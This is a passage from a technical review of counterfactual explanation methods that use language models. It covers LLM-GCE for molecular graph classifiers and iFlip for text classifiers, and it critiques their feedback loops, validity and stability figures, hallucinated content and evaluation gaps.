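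### Molecules as graphs and as text

The explained model is a graph neural network, which takes connected points as input, in this case atoms connected by bonds. Each layer updates the numbers that represent an atom using those of its neighbours, so after two layers they reflect the atom's surroundings up to two bonds away. The network then combines all the atoms into one list of numbers and predicts a label. He and colleagues trained a two-layer network for each of five datasets. Test accuracy ranged from 76% for mutagenicity (whether a compound causes mutations) to 99% for activity against HIV.

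Language models usually read molecules as SMILES strings, which represent each molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO, two carbons followed by an oxygen, and the notation leaves out the hydrogens. Parentheses mark branches and matching digits mark where a ring closes, so benzene is c1ccccc1. A string is invalid if it is malformed, for example with an unmatched parenthesis, or if it gives an atom more bonds than its valence allows. RDKit, a widely used chemistry program, detects both kinds of error.

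He et al. tried the simplest approach, which was to ask GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for a minimal edit to a molecule's SMILES string that would put the molecule in the desired class. GPT-4 produced no valid counterfactuals on any of the five datasets, and GPT-3.5 refused. They therefore had another program construct the molecule, following instructions from the language model.

### One round of dynamic feedback

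Before the loop starts, GPT-4 describes each molecule in a sentence with a fixed format. The sentence lists up to four functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour, and names the one that "may be the most influential" for the property. GPT-4 sometimes misidentified the groups, and the researchers then prompted it again until the answer was satisfactory. They don't report how often this happened.

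One round then has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5-Turbo reads the molecule's SMILES string and the name of the influential group. It suggests a substitute group in at most three words, and its answer goes into the sentence.
2. In the autoencoder, BERT encodes the sentence, the program joins this code to the classifier's own representation of the original molecule, and a decoder outputs atoms and bonds.
3. The classifier calculates the probability that the new molecule has the property.
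4. GPT-3.5-Turbo receives the new molecule's SMILES string and this probability. It may replace one functional group in the sentence, which goes back to the autoencoder.

Suppose the classifier labels nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached, as mutagenic. GPT-4 has named the nitro group as the likely cause, and GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests replacing it with hydroxyl. The decoder builds a molecule from the revised sentence, and the classifier still gives a 70% probability of mutagenicity. GPT-3.5-Turbo receives the string and this probability, and might now propose carboxyl instead. But the decoder isn't constrained to match the sentence, so the molecule the classifier scored may not have contained a hydroxyl group.

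The external feedback to GPT-3.5-Turbo measures only how close the molecule is to the target class, not whether the molecule could exist. The researchers use RDKit only to evaluate the results. An impossible molecule can therefore receive a high score, and the language model would have to detect the fault from the SMILES string. The feedback prompt also doesn't list the groups that have already failed, whereas Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft in the prompt.

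The loop has no early stopping either. In every epoch (one pass through the training data), it runs for a fixed number of rounds, three in the main experiments.

The procedure does not check whether GPT-4 has identified the classifier's actual reasons for a prediction. GPT-4 picks the influential group from the molecule's structure and the meaning of the label, without access to the classifier's internals. Its choice may be chemically sound, but a classifier with 76% accuracy on mutagenicity could easily rely on something else.

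### What the autoencoder learns between rounds

The autoencoder also changes during the loop, because training continues between rounds of feedback. He and colleagues give its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as:

L = α·L_dist + β·L_pred − L_KL

With x for the original molecule, x′ for the counterfactual, f for the classifier, y′ for the target label, s for the sentence and e for the compact code, the three terms are:

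- L_dist = Σ d(x, x′), the distance between each molecule and its counterfactual, added up over the dataset. The distance covers bonds, atom types and bond types.
- L_pred = −log P(f(x′) = y′), which is large when the classifier thinks the target label unlikely.
- L_KL = KL[Q(e | x, s, y′) ‖ P(e | s, y′)], which measures how far the codes that the encoder produces for this molecule depart from those expected from the sentence and target label alone.

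The weights α and β set the balance between staying close to the original and reaching the target. He and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.5β and β.

The minus sign before L_KL looks like a misprint. The loss is derived from a lower bound on the probability of a good counterfactual. Training should maximize that bound but minimize the loss, so the sign should be plus.

Neither the feedback nor the loss accounts for chemical stability. Any chemistry the system gets right must come from GPT-3.5-Turbo's general knowledge or from staying close to the original molecule, which is real.

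### Validity before and after the chemical check

He et al. report validity both before and after excluding molecules that RDKit finds chemically unstable. The table compares LLM-GCE with CLEAR, an earlier system that generates counterfactual graphs without a language model. Both systems score 100% on all five datasets before unstable molecules are excluded. The figures after ± show the spread.

| Dataset | Property | LLM-GCE, valid and stable | CLEAR, valid and stable |
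|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | crosses the blood-brain barrier | 38.25 ± 10.25% | 9.56 ± 8.34% |
| ClinTox | toxic in clinical use | 30.86 ± 26.41% | 1.33 ± 1.89% |
| Mutagenicity | causes mutations | 13.52 ± 9.93% | 4.89 ± 6.92% |
| Tox21 | toxic in laboratory tests | 3.70 ± 4.01% | 0.00% |
| AIDS | active against HIV | 0.25 ± 0.27% | 2.56 ± 3.10% |

LLM-GCE thus has no false flips on any dataset, but most of its counterfactuals describe molecules that can't exist, a problem that validity alone doesn't reveal. On BBBP, its best dataset, more than 60% fail the chemical check, and the unweighted average failure rate over the five datasets is about 83%.

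LLM-GCE still compares favourably with earlier methods. It beats CLEAR on four of the five datasets, and the three simpler baselines never exceed 0.74% after the check. On AIDS, however, LLM-GCE does no better than any of those three baselines, scoring 0.25%, equivalent to one molecule in 400. CLEAR scores higher on that dataset, although the spread of its scores is larger than their average.

The ClinTox result is particularly unstable. Its spread of 26.41 points is nearly as large as its average, and the paper's appendix gives 12.04 ± 7.15% for what appears to be the same system and data. The appendix figure for AIDS is also lower, at 0.05%.

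Those appendix figures come from a test of different text encoders. When He and colleagues replaced BERT with a similar model, the share of valid and stable molecules on ClinTox fell from 12.04% to 0.19% with DeBERTa and to zero with ELECTRA. The encoder only reads the sentence, so whether a molecule is chemically possible seems to depend at least as much on the autoencoder as on what the language model suggests.

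### How much the feedback contributes

To measure the effect of feedback, He and colleagues ran LLM-GCE on BBBP without revising the initial sentence. They report that validity fell significantly and distance rose slightly. When they kept the feedback but froze the autoencoder, validity fell dramatically. Omitting the encoder's preliminary training had only a small effect.

This is reasonable evidence that the feedback helps, but it doesn't show that the sentences became more truthful. Each new sentence also gives the autoencoder more varied training material, which might help even if later sentences were no more accurate than the first. The result with the frozen autoencoder fits this reading, since He and colleagues suggest that a frozen autoencoder produces few and less diverse counterfactuals. They didn't score the sentences from each round, which would be necessary to separate the two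 effects.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The chart of these variants includes the complete system, but its validity axis ends at around 10%, while the main results report 38.25% validity for that system on the same dataset. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

He and colleagues then varied the number of feedback rounds from one to five, again on BBBP. Validity stopped improving after two rounds, while distance hardly changed. They say a few rounds can help, but adding more may worsen hallucinations.

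They did not test that conjecture. The experiment measured validity and distance, not the amount of invented content, and validity levelled off with no reported decline. The rounds are presumably per epoch, as in the main experiments. If so, even the one-round setting involves many revisions over a training run, and the levelling-off after two rounds is weak evidence about how often a language model should revise a single finished answer.

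*GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the number of rounds. It studied language models that generate graphs from written instructions. A program checked each graph against the instructions and reported any failures, and the model tried again. Across three target models, improvement levelled off after about five rounds. Telling the model only whether the graph had passed produced 75% of the gain from full feedback.

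Some of Wei and colleagues' instructions required knowledge of a subject area, such as what real graphs in that area look like, and the reference collection for these tasks included molecules. None of the 24 combinations of feedback type and number of rounds made a difference on these tasks. Wei and colleagues conclude that such tasks need retrieval of outside knowledge more than further attempts. The result supports the view that extra rounds won't give a model the chemistry knowledge it lacks, but it doesn't support the claim that they make hallucination worse, since performance stayed flat.

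### Two individual molecules

The paper's clearest example of hallucinated content comes from Tox21. The original molecule has two fused carbon rings attached to a smaller ring that contains nitrogen. LLM-GCE returned an invalid counterfactual, a long chain of carbon and nitrogen with no rings. The chain also contained oxygen and sulfur, which are absent from the original and which He and colleagues describe as hallucinated.

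They nevertheless see some improvement over CF-GNNExplainer, a baseline that returned four disconnected fragments, because LLM-GCE's chain includes nitrogen and avoids "hallucinating double bonds". This is generous, since the original molecule has a carbon-nitrogen double bond, and leaving out double bonds also departs from the original.

A valid counterfactual can contain new atoms, since replacing a functional group often introduces some. If GPT-3.5-Turbo suggested a group containing sulfur and oxygen, the decoder was right to add them, and the error came from the suggestion or another part of the system. If it suggested something else, the decoder invented those atoms. He et al. don't print the sentence that led to this molecule, so readers can't tell which part of the system hallucinated.

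A second example raises doubts about the successes. For molecule 450 in BBBP, the paper contrasts an impossible output from CLEAR with a stable one from LLM-GCE. But it prints the same string, CSC1OC(C)(C)OC1=O, for both LLM-GCE's counterfactual and what it calls the ground truth, which seems to mean the original molecule. If so, a deterministic classifier would make the same prediction for both.

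This may be a copying error, or it could result from rounding. The decoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each possible bond, and only those above 0.5 become bonds in the final molecule. The classifier accepts fractional bonds, so if it scored the molecule before rounding, the prediction could change while the rounded molecule stayed identical to the original. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, found that another system, D4Explainer, did score its counterfactuals on fractional bonds. They rounded its outputs and ran the classifier again before comparing D4Explainer with other methods. It is unknown whether LLM-GCE has the same flaw.

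Judging by the distance figures, molecule 450 might not be an isolated case. He and colleagues' distance measure adds at least 10 for each lost bond, and the average for valid and stable counterfactuals on ClinTox is 0.95. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, most of those molecules must have kept all their original bonds. The average over all ClinTox counterfactuals, including the impossible ones, is 42.89.

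He and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to the input being a real molecule, which large changes are more likely to break. If so, the molecules that pass the chemical check may pass mainly because they are close copies of a real one. Passing would then be weak evidence that the language model had contributed any chemical knowledge.

### What a chemical check can establish

The chemical check can pass outputs that explain nothing about the original molecule. He and colleagues found that most of CLEAR's stable outputs were disconnected carbon atoms. These pass because RDKit fills any free places on an atom with hydrogen, so it treats a lone carbon as methane, a real substance. *GCFX* (2026), which introduces a different graph explainer, also reports nonsensical molecular fragments from CLEAR.

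The result also depends on how researchers convert a graph into a molecule. He and colleagues adapted two of their baselines to only remove bonds, and neither produced any stable counterfactuals on Mutagenicity. Bechtoldt and Bender tested CF², another method that only removes bonds, and 51% of its counterfactuals on the same dataset passed RDKit's checks. Different methods and classifiers may account for part of the gap. Still, a score of zero is surprising, because removing a bond can't give an atom too many bonds. Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

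A repair experiment shows most clearly that a stable molecule can still be the wrong one. In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write SMILES strings from descriptions of known molecules. When RDKit rejected a string, a language model tried to correct it using the description, repeating until RDKit accepted the result or the attempts ran out. The researchers also tried repairing strings with fixed grammatical rules instead of a language model. Because each description had one correct answer, they could measure correctness separately from stability.

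| Draft written by | Repair | Accepted by RDKit | Exactly correct | Text overlap with correct string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 88.7% | 13.9% | 0.790 |
| GPT-3.5 | loop with GPT-3.5 | 96.7% | 14.1% | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5 | fixed rules | 100% | 14.1% | 0.778 |
| GPT-4 | none | 89.9% | 28.0% | 0.857 |
| GPT-4 | loop with GPT-3.5 | 98.1% | 28.0% | 0.772 |
| GPT-4 | fixed rules | 100% | 28.2% | 0.846 |

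For GPT-4's drafts, the loop made another 8.2% of the strings valid in RDKit but didn't make any more of them correct. Overlap with the correct strings fell, which means the repairs moved the strings further from the molecules described. The loop replaced impossible molecules with possible but wrong ones. The fixed rules did better on all three measures for these drafts, so a language model wasn't the best tool for fixing this fault.

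These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may repair strings with less damage. The experiment also tested drawing a known molecule rather than explaining a classifier. Counterfactuals have no single correct answer, so a molecule that differs more from the original might still be a usable one, though less minimal. But a check that can't distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones in this simpler task can't do so for counterfactuals either.

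Chemists sometimes apply a stricter standard than stability. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) scores counterfactual molecules on synthetic accessibility, an estimate of how easily a laboratory could make them. It also reports the share of valid molecules before any filtering, which helps readers judge the generator. A filter can raise that share to any level by discarding invalid molecules.

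Hallucination in LLM-GCE's sentences could have been counted directly. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) does this for models that describe molecules. The researchers compiled a vetted list of the functional groups in each molecule, asked models to name the groups present, and recorded the share of molecules for which a model named at least one that wasn't there. Their own model had roughly half the hallucination rate of strong molecular language models. LLM-GCE's sentences also consist of functional groups, so the same count would work on GPT-4's initial descriptions. Repeating the check after each round could also show whether the decoder's molecule contains the group that GPT-3.5-Turbo specified.

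### Putting chemistry into the feedback

The most obvious addition to LLM-GCE would be to tell the language model when a molecule is impossible, and why. In *AgentDrug*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2024) do this for a related task, editing molecules to improve their properties. They call chemically invalid output "molecule hallucination". Their system has two nested loops. In the inner loop, RDKit's error message goes back to the language model, which revises the string until RDKit accepts it. The outer loop then reports how far each property is from its target and in which direction it should move.

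With Qwen 2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, Le and colleagues report accuracy gains of 20.7% and 28.9% over earlier methods on six single-property tasks, using the looser of two thresholds. Accuracy here means reaching the property target. The system also retrieves similar molecules as examples, so the gains can't be attributed to the error messages alone. Le and colleagues define hallucination as invalidity, so a loop that runs until the molecule is valid removes it by definition. The loop doesn't prevent the problem Tao and colleagues found, where a molecule is valid but bears little relation to the request.

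*Closing the Prior-Posterior Loop* (2026) more broadly criticizes molecular design systems that return only a score, a verdict or a brief summary. The language model receives no explanation of why a molecule failed, so the process resembles trial and error. The probability that LLM-GCE returns is feedback of this kind. The paper proposes returning computed properties of the molecules, so that the model can connect a change in structure with its effect. *SEISMO* (2026) describes an agent that receives scores, their components and explanations, and has access to the full history of its attempts.

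Both systems design molecules and have no prediction to explain. Richer feedback would be harder to obtain for counterfactual explanations, because the explanation itself is supposed to show why the classifier gave a certain probability. Information about chemical stability doesn't have this difficulty.

### Methods that don't need the loop

A method can also avoid impossible molecules from the start. *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* presents MMACE, which makes small changes to a molecule written in SELFIES, a notation in which every string corresponds to a possible molecule. MMACE looks for changes that alter the classifier's prediction. Its developers decided against editing the molecular graph directly because most such edits break valence rules. MMACE works with any classifier and doesn't need a trained generator or a language model.

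Bechtoldt and Bender instead use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into graphs like those in its training data. Their method records the noise that would reproduce the original molecule, then replays it with the target label, so that it changes only the parts of the molecule most affected by the label. On Mutagenicity, 97% of the resulting counterfactuals changed the classifier's prediction and RDKit accepted 74%, though a second table gives 82% for what seems to be the same setting. LLM-GCE's 13.52% on this dataset comes from a different classifier and procedure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that learning from real molecules worked better than GPT-3.5-Turbo's suggestions. The diffusion method doesn't solve the problem either, since only 36% of its counterfactuals passed RDKit on a dataset about benzene rings.

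Bechtoldt and Bender also tested whether a flip depends on accidental features of one classifier. They trained a second classifier to imitate the first and checked whether the counterfactual changed its prediction too. For one method, XPlore, 92% of counterfactuals changed the first classifier's prediction on Mutagenicity, but only 59% changed both. Flip rates also moved by up to 30 percentage points when a shared classifier replaced the one a method's developers had used. LLM-GCE's perfect validity before the chemical check was measured with one classifier per dataset. Most of the molecules behind that result are impossible, and so unlike anything the classifier saw in training, which means some of the flips could well depend on accidental features of that classifier. A flip that only one classifier shows is information about that classifier, but it reveals little about the chemistry.

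There seems to be no published replication of LLM-GCE that would settle these questions. Bechtoldt and Bender mention it among earlier methods but leave it out of their comparison. *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), which uses language models to explain graph networks in a different way, describes LLM-GCE's dynamic feedback as a way to counter hallucination but reports no new test of it.

Giorgi and colleagues, in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, give the language model a smaller role. Existing graph explainers produce valid counterfactuals, which open-source language models then describe for non-experts. The language model therefore can't build an impossible molecule, but it can still misdescribe the change or give a wrong reason for it.

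## Rewriting text until the classifier changes its label

With text, the language model can write the altered input itself, and the classifier receives that exact text without a decoder in between. But text has no equivalent of the valence rules, since a classifier will label any string of words, however odd. Researchers have mostly tried to fix false flips. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of explaining a BERT classifier. The newer methods, which used language models, wrote natural text but often failed to change the classifier's output. Older methods, which swap words using the classifier's internal calculations, were better at changing it.

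iFlip, the system that Wang and colleagues built, runs each draft through the classifier and sends the failures back to the language model. Its final texts contain far fewer false flips than those of earlier methods, though less of the improvement comes from revision than the headline figures suggest.

### The iFlip loop

Let M be the explained model and G the generator. M reads the original text x and predicts a label y, and the program picks a different target label ỹ. The loop then runs as follows:

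1. The generator writes a draft, x̃₀ = G(x, y, ỹ).
2. The explained model classifies the draft. If M(x̃) = ỹ, the program returns the draft and stops.
3. Otherwise the generator receives feedback fₖ and writes a revision, x̃ₖ = G(x, x̃ₖ₋₁, y, ỹ, fₖ).
4. The program goes back to step 2, unless the generator has already made K revisions. In the main experiments K is 5.

The generator's prompt contains the original text, the latest draft, the two labels and the feedback. Unlike Self-Refine, iFlip leaves out earlier drafts, so the generator may repeat an edit that failed two rounds before. The prompt also includes an instruction to make minimal changes, but the loop never measures how much the text has changed.

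Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of feedback:

- *Confidence*: the label that the classifier gave the draft, with its confidence as a percentage.
- *Word importance*: a list of the words that most influenced the classifier. Four standard attribution methods (SHAP, LIME, AttnLRP and Gradient × Input) produced these lists, which contain ten words or a tenth of the text, whichever is more.
- *Written criticism*: the generator analyses its own draft and suggests improvements, and a second prompt asks it to revise the text accordingly.

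The first two kinds of feedback are external, and the written criticism is intrinsic. But even with written criticism, the classifier's output determines which drafts need revising and when to stop, regardless of how the generator rates its own draft. No version of iFlip is therefore purely intrinsic self-correction.

Language models tend to favour their own output. *Refining Financial Consumer Complaints through Multi-Scale Model Interaction* (2025) cites evidence that adding a self-evaluation step to a refinement loop amplifies this bias, so its method gets feedback from trained classifiers or other language models.

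It is unclear how Wang and colleagues prompt the generator after a draft fails to get the desired label. In the appendix's prompts for confidence and word importance, they tell the generator that its draft already has that label and ask it to make the edits smaller. This wording fits their experiments without early stopping, but it can't be right for a failed draft, and the appendix includes no other version.

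### A takeover story in two drafts

One example in the appendix starts with a news item about Gold Fields winning an appeal in its fight against a hostile $7.1 billion takeover by Harmony Gold Mining. The takeover would create the world's largest gold producer. The classifier labels the item Business, and the generator has to rewrite it so that the label changes to World.

In the model's first draft, Gold Fields wins a "global appeal" to address "international concerns". The draft removes the takeover and its price and adds that the United Nations is worried about global stability, but it keeps Harmony and the court case. The classifier still labels the text Business, so this draft would have been a false flip.

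The revision drops Harmony and describes a worldwide debate about how mining affects international stability. It still says the United Nations is concerned. This time the classifier labels it World, and the loop stops.

Wang and colleagues consider the second version more complete and more realistic than the first. The revision removed a false flip but kept the worried United Nations, which the generator had invented in its first draft. Turning a business story into a world story requires some invention, so this alone isn't an error. The larger problem is that little of the original survives. The classifier may have responded to the missing takeover, to the United Nations or to the phrase "world stage", and a reader can't tell which without testing the changes separately.

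### Earlier methods: FIZLE, CGG and Causal What-Ifs

Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with five earlier methods. Two, BAE and Polyjuice, use small, older language models to alter the text. The other three use the same generators as iFlip.

FIZLE is the simplest of these methods. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of it, both of which prompt a language model to explain the predictions of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The "naive" version states the classifier's label and asks for minimal changes to the text that would produce a different label. The "guided" version first asks the language model which words caused the prediction, then tells it to change only a minimal set of those words.

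The naive prompt had the higher flip rate in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, while the guided prompt generally produced text closer to the original. On news items, GPT-4o flipped 90.1% of labels with the naive prompt, at a similarity of 0.41, and 62.5% with the guided prompt, at a similarity of 0.74. GPT-4o-mini flipped the label of every film review with the naive prompt, but it rewrote the reviews heavily (similarity 0.63). Wang and colleagues used the naive prompt as their baseline.

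The generator has no access to DistilBERT, so the causes it lists in response to the guided prompt are guesses about what produced DistilBERT's label. *FitCF* (2025) refers to "hallucinated important words" in such lists and replaces them with words from an attribution method. It also runs finished counterfactuals through BERT and keeps only those that change the label as examples for later prompts.

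CGG also takes its list of words from the classifier. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, calculated which quarter of the words had the most influence on a BERT classifier and put them in the prompt, along with a worked example. With this prompt, the generators changed 70–75% of the important words in sentence pairs, up from 0–40%.

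This did little to raise the flip rate. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 93% to 94% on film reviews and fell from 45% to 40% on sentence pairs. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The words that support the current label may not be the ones that would produce a different label, and the generator may choose poor replacements. In one failed attempt, Llama 2 changed "standing" to "stands", which changed neither the meaning nor the label.

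A second method in the same paper worked much better. CGV gives the generator no hints about words. It samples several drafts (five for a film review, ten for a sentence pair), has the classifier label them all, and returns the closest one that reached the target label:

x′ = argmin d(x̂ᵢ, x) over the drafts with f(x̂ᵢ) = y′

With the same Llama model, the flip rate rose to 99% on film reviews and 84% on sentence pairs, although the generator never revised anything. Wang and colleagues included CGG in their comparison but not CGV. FIZLE and CGG produce a single draft without checking it, so iFlip's advantage over them combines the effects of checking, retrying and feedback.

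Causal What-Ifs, by Narendra and Chatterjee (2025), is the only baseline that revises repeatedly. According to Wang and colleagues, a language-model agent reflects on its own counterfactual and improves it over up to five rounds, looking for causally consistent edits without external feedback. They say that after it identifies a valid draft, it keeps looking for a smaller edit instead of stopping early, but one passage in their appendix lists it among the methods that stop early. They also don't explain how it identifies a valid draft without feedback from the classifier.

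### Flip rates and similarity

The experiments used three open generators, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The generators explained BERT classifiers, one for each of three datasets. IMDb has film reviews with two labels, AG News has news articles with four topic labels, and SNLI has sentence pairs with three labels. For SNLI, the generators edited the premise and the hypothesis in separate runs. BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the program classified long texts in overlapping sections and took a majority vote.

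The table gives the label flip rate and, after the slash, the cosine similarity between the original and the counterfactual. Each figure is an average over the three generators, and the iFlip column shows the version with written criticism.

| Task | FIZLE | CGG | Causal What-Ifs | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 73% / 0.78 | 88% / 0.86 | 89% / 0.80 | 99% / 0.87 |
| News topics | 30% / 0.72 | 47% / 0.59 | 49% / 0.55 | 79% / 0.53 |
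| Sentence pairs, editing the premise | 39% / 0.84 | 23% / 0.87 | 42% / 0.84 | 60% / 0.87 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the hypothesis | 49% / 0.91 | 27% / 0.94 | 48% / 0.91 | 73% / 0.89 |

On news, each earlier method failed to change the label for at least half of its texts, compared with about one in five for iFlip. When the generator edited a premise, four in ten texts still failed after up to five revisions. These failures are less harmful than those of a single-pass method, because the classifier has already labeled the final draft and the failure is known. A program could report that it found no counterfactual instead of showing the reader a false one.

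Wang and colleagues report that iFlip's validity is on average 78.8% higher than that of the baselines, with 4.95% lower similarity, and 52.8% higher than that of Causal What-Ifs. Their introduction, however, gives 57.8% higher validity and 8.3% lower similarity. These are all relative changes, and cases where a baseline almost never worked probably have a large effect on them. With Qwen on news, for example, FIZLE flipped 16.4% of labels and iFlip 73.2%, a relative gain of more than 300%.

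Averaging the flip rates themselves gives iFlip a smaller advantage. Over the twelve combinations of generator and task, iFlip with written criticism flipped 78% of labels, Causal What-Ifs 57%, FIZLE 48% and CGG 46%. The lead over Causal What-Ifs is then 21 percentage points, or 37% in relative terms, which is still a large improvement. Causal What-Ifs searches for smaller edits, but its average similarity was 0.77, no higher than iFlip's 0.79.

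The similarity figures include texts that failed to change the label. FIZLE's high similarity on news therefore comes partly from edits that were too small to work, and comparing only valid counterfactuals might be more favourable to iFlip.

### How much of the gain comes from revising

On film reviews, almost none of iFlip's advantage over FIZLE comes from revision. The loop stopped after an average of 0.13 revisions for OLMo, 0.05 for Qwen and 0.01 for Llama, so nearly every successful text was a first draft. OLMo's first drafts must have succeeded at least about 85% of the time, compared with 58.5% for FIZLE using the same model. The difference is probably due to the wording of the first prompt, because iFlip's includes a task-specific hint that FIZLE's lacks.

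Harder tasks needed more revisions. Successful edits to news items took 0.8 to 1.5 revisions on average, depending on the generator, and successful edits to premises took 2.2 to 3.2. The loop's effect was also clearest for premises. Fewer than 30% of first drafts changed the label, but with OLMo, 56% to 66% did after revision, depending on the type of feedback. Revision removed many false flips in premises, either because of the feedback or simply because the generator got more attempts.

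The choice of classifier also affects the comparison. Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, as the explained model and Llama as the generator. iFlip kept a clear lead on news, flipping 91.5% of labels against 74.8% for the best baseline. But FIZLE did better on premises, flipping 75.9% of labels in a single pass, while iFlip flipped at most 73.0% and produced texts that were less similar to the originals.

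FIZLE had flipped only 40.2% of BERT's labels on that task with the same generator, and its prompt contains nothing specific to the classifier except the original label. Some of FIZLE's weakness in the main table may therefore be due to that particular BERT model. FIZLE may also benefit from how the flip rate is calculated, because a draft counts as a flip even if the classifier gives it the wrong new label. iFlip would keep revising such a draft and might bring the original label back.

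A stronger generator might also need the revision loop less. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now old models, flipped 84% and 90% of news labels in a single pass. Llama with iFlip reached 90% after up to five revisions. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, and GPT-4o changed a great deal of text to reach its 90%.

### A flip to the wrong label

In one failure in the appendix, the premise describes a small girl pushing a pink scooter over grass, with trees behind her, and the hypothesis is that she is outside. The BERT classifier labels this pair neutral, although most people would say that the hypothesis follows. iFlip had to edit the premise so that the label would change to "contradiction".

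In the first round, the generator reasonably moved the girl indoors, but the classifier still labeled the text "neutral". The second output was unusable, and the third, also set indoors, was again labeled "neutral". In the fourth, the girl was riding her scooter indoors, and the classifier wrongly labeled this as entailing that she is outside.

Any reader, or a critic that judged only the English, would accept the first edit as a contradiction, but for this classifier it was a false flip. The published formula would score the fourth version as a success because the label changed, even though it didn't change to the target label.

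In this example, the classifier evidently doesn't handle "indoors" and "outside" as a person would. Someone debugging it would want to know that, and a good counterfactual explanation could have revealed it, but the loop counts the result as a failed attempt.

### Three raters and ten news items

The user study covered ten news items. Three people rated the counterfactuals from CGG, FIZLE and iFlip on a scale from 1 to 6, which gives 30 ratings per method on each question.

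| Question | CGG | FIZLE | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: does the text support the new label? | 2.83 | 3.27 | 5.10 |
| Satisfaction: does it show how to reach another outcome? | 2.67 | 2.93 | 5.13 |
| Feasibility: is the change realistic and practical? | 2.80 | 3.40 | 4.83 |

The differences are large, and the raters agreed well with one another, especially on the last two questions. iFlip scored 83% above the average of the two baselines on overall satisfaction. Three language models acting as judges also preferred it, by smaller margins. But the study used only ten items from one dataset, which is too few for precise conclusions, and it left out Causal What-Ifs, the strongest baseline.

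The judges may also have been given incorrect data. In one printed example, CGG's counterfactual kept the label Business but is marked as flipped, while FIZLE's changed from Business to Sports but is marked as not flipped. The judges' prompt includes this field, so if the error is in the data as well as the printed table, it could have affected their scores.

The feasibility score is the study's closest measure of unsupported content. Raters are instructed to give a low score to a counterfactual in which Apple wins the World Cup. But the score also covers whether a change is practical and actionable, so it can't be converted into a rate of invented content.

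An edit can score well on completeness by adding invented details. In one story, the Senate passes a $136 billion corporate tax bill, which iFlip changed into a research bill that funds quantum computing and biotechnology and supports work with NASA, Google and MIT. The raters gave this edit 5, 5 and 6 for completeness. None of those institutions appears in the visible part of the original story. Naming them makes the new topic unmistakable, which is what the raters were asked to judge, but it also takes the text further from a minimal edit.

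Wang and colleagues found that the baselines repeatedly made incomplete or unnatural edits. In one incomplete edit, CGG replaced several business terms in the Senate story with scientific ones but left enough business terms that the classifier still labeled it Business. An unnatural edit by FIZLE, meant to turn a story about an IBM supercomputer into sports news, described IBM as a "tennis giant" with the world's fastest serve, and the classifier still labeled the story Sci/Tech.

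The IBM text is a false flip and also contains unsupported content. A loop that checks only the label would reject it as a false flip. If the classifier had answered "Sports", the loop would have accepted the text despite its unsupported reference to a tennis giant. Wang and colleagues argue that iterative refinement reduces both errors, and illustrate this with the Gold Fields story. They didn't count either error before and after revision. Their results are good evidence of fewer false flips, but they didn't measure unsupported content separately or test whether the edits identify the classifier's actual reasons.

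### What each kind of feedback costs

Averaged over all generators and tasks, the flip rate was 78% with written criticism, 76% with confidence and between 73% and 75% with the four kinds of word lists. Wang and colleagues suspect that the lists did worse because the generators don't change only the listed words and often rephrase whole sentences. Combining the types of feedback gave the highest average.

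Written criticism is expensive, because the generator has to write an analysis before every revision. For OLMo on a single graphics card, the running times in hours were:

| Task | Confidence | Word importance | Written criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.4 | 3.2–3.8 | 4.6 |
| News topics | 7.3 | 7.2–9.9 | 17.9 |
| Premises | 1.4 | 1.6–4.8 | 7.6 |
| Hypotheses | 0.9 | 1.1–3.5 | 5.3 |

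The four tasks together took about 13 hours with the classifier's confidence as feedback and 35 hours with written criticism. With criticism instead of confidence, the average flip rate fell from 81% to 78% for OLMo, rose from 69% to 77% for Qwen, and rose by about one point for Llama. The classifier's confidence takes almost no compute to obtain, so it seems a sensible first choice for a small generator.

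### A classifier with its labels reversed

As with self-explanation, a generator can often change a classifier's label using only its general knowledge of the task. Nguyen and colleagues devised a test that separates this general knowledge from knowledge of the classifier. They trained a simple classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped, so it classified most good reviews as negative and most bad ones as positive, with an accuracy of 17%.

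Suppose this classifier labels a glowing review "negative". To change the label to "positive", the generator has to make the review less favorable. A generator that relies on the usual meaning of "positive" will add praise, and the label won't change.

The generators mostly followed their own knowledge, even though they had the classifier's most important words and the prompt asked them to adapt to the reversed labels. With CGG, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 94% for the accurate classifier and 28% for the reversed one. GPT-4o-mini's rates were 97% and 38%.

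CGV did much better, scoring 76% with Llama 3.1 and 79% with GPT-4o-mini. Having the classifier choose among several drafts evidently helped more than telling the generator about the classifier beforehand. This doesn't show that the generator had inferred how the classifier works, because one of five varied drafts may well push the classifier toward the target label by chance.

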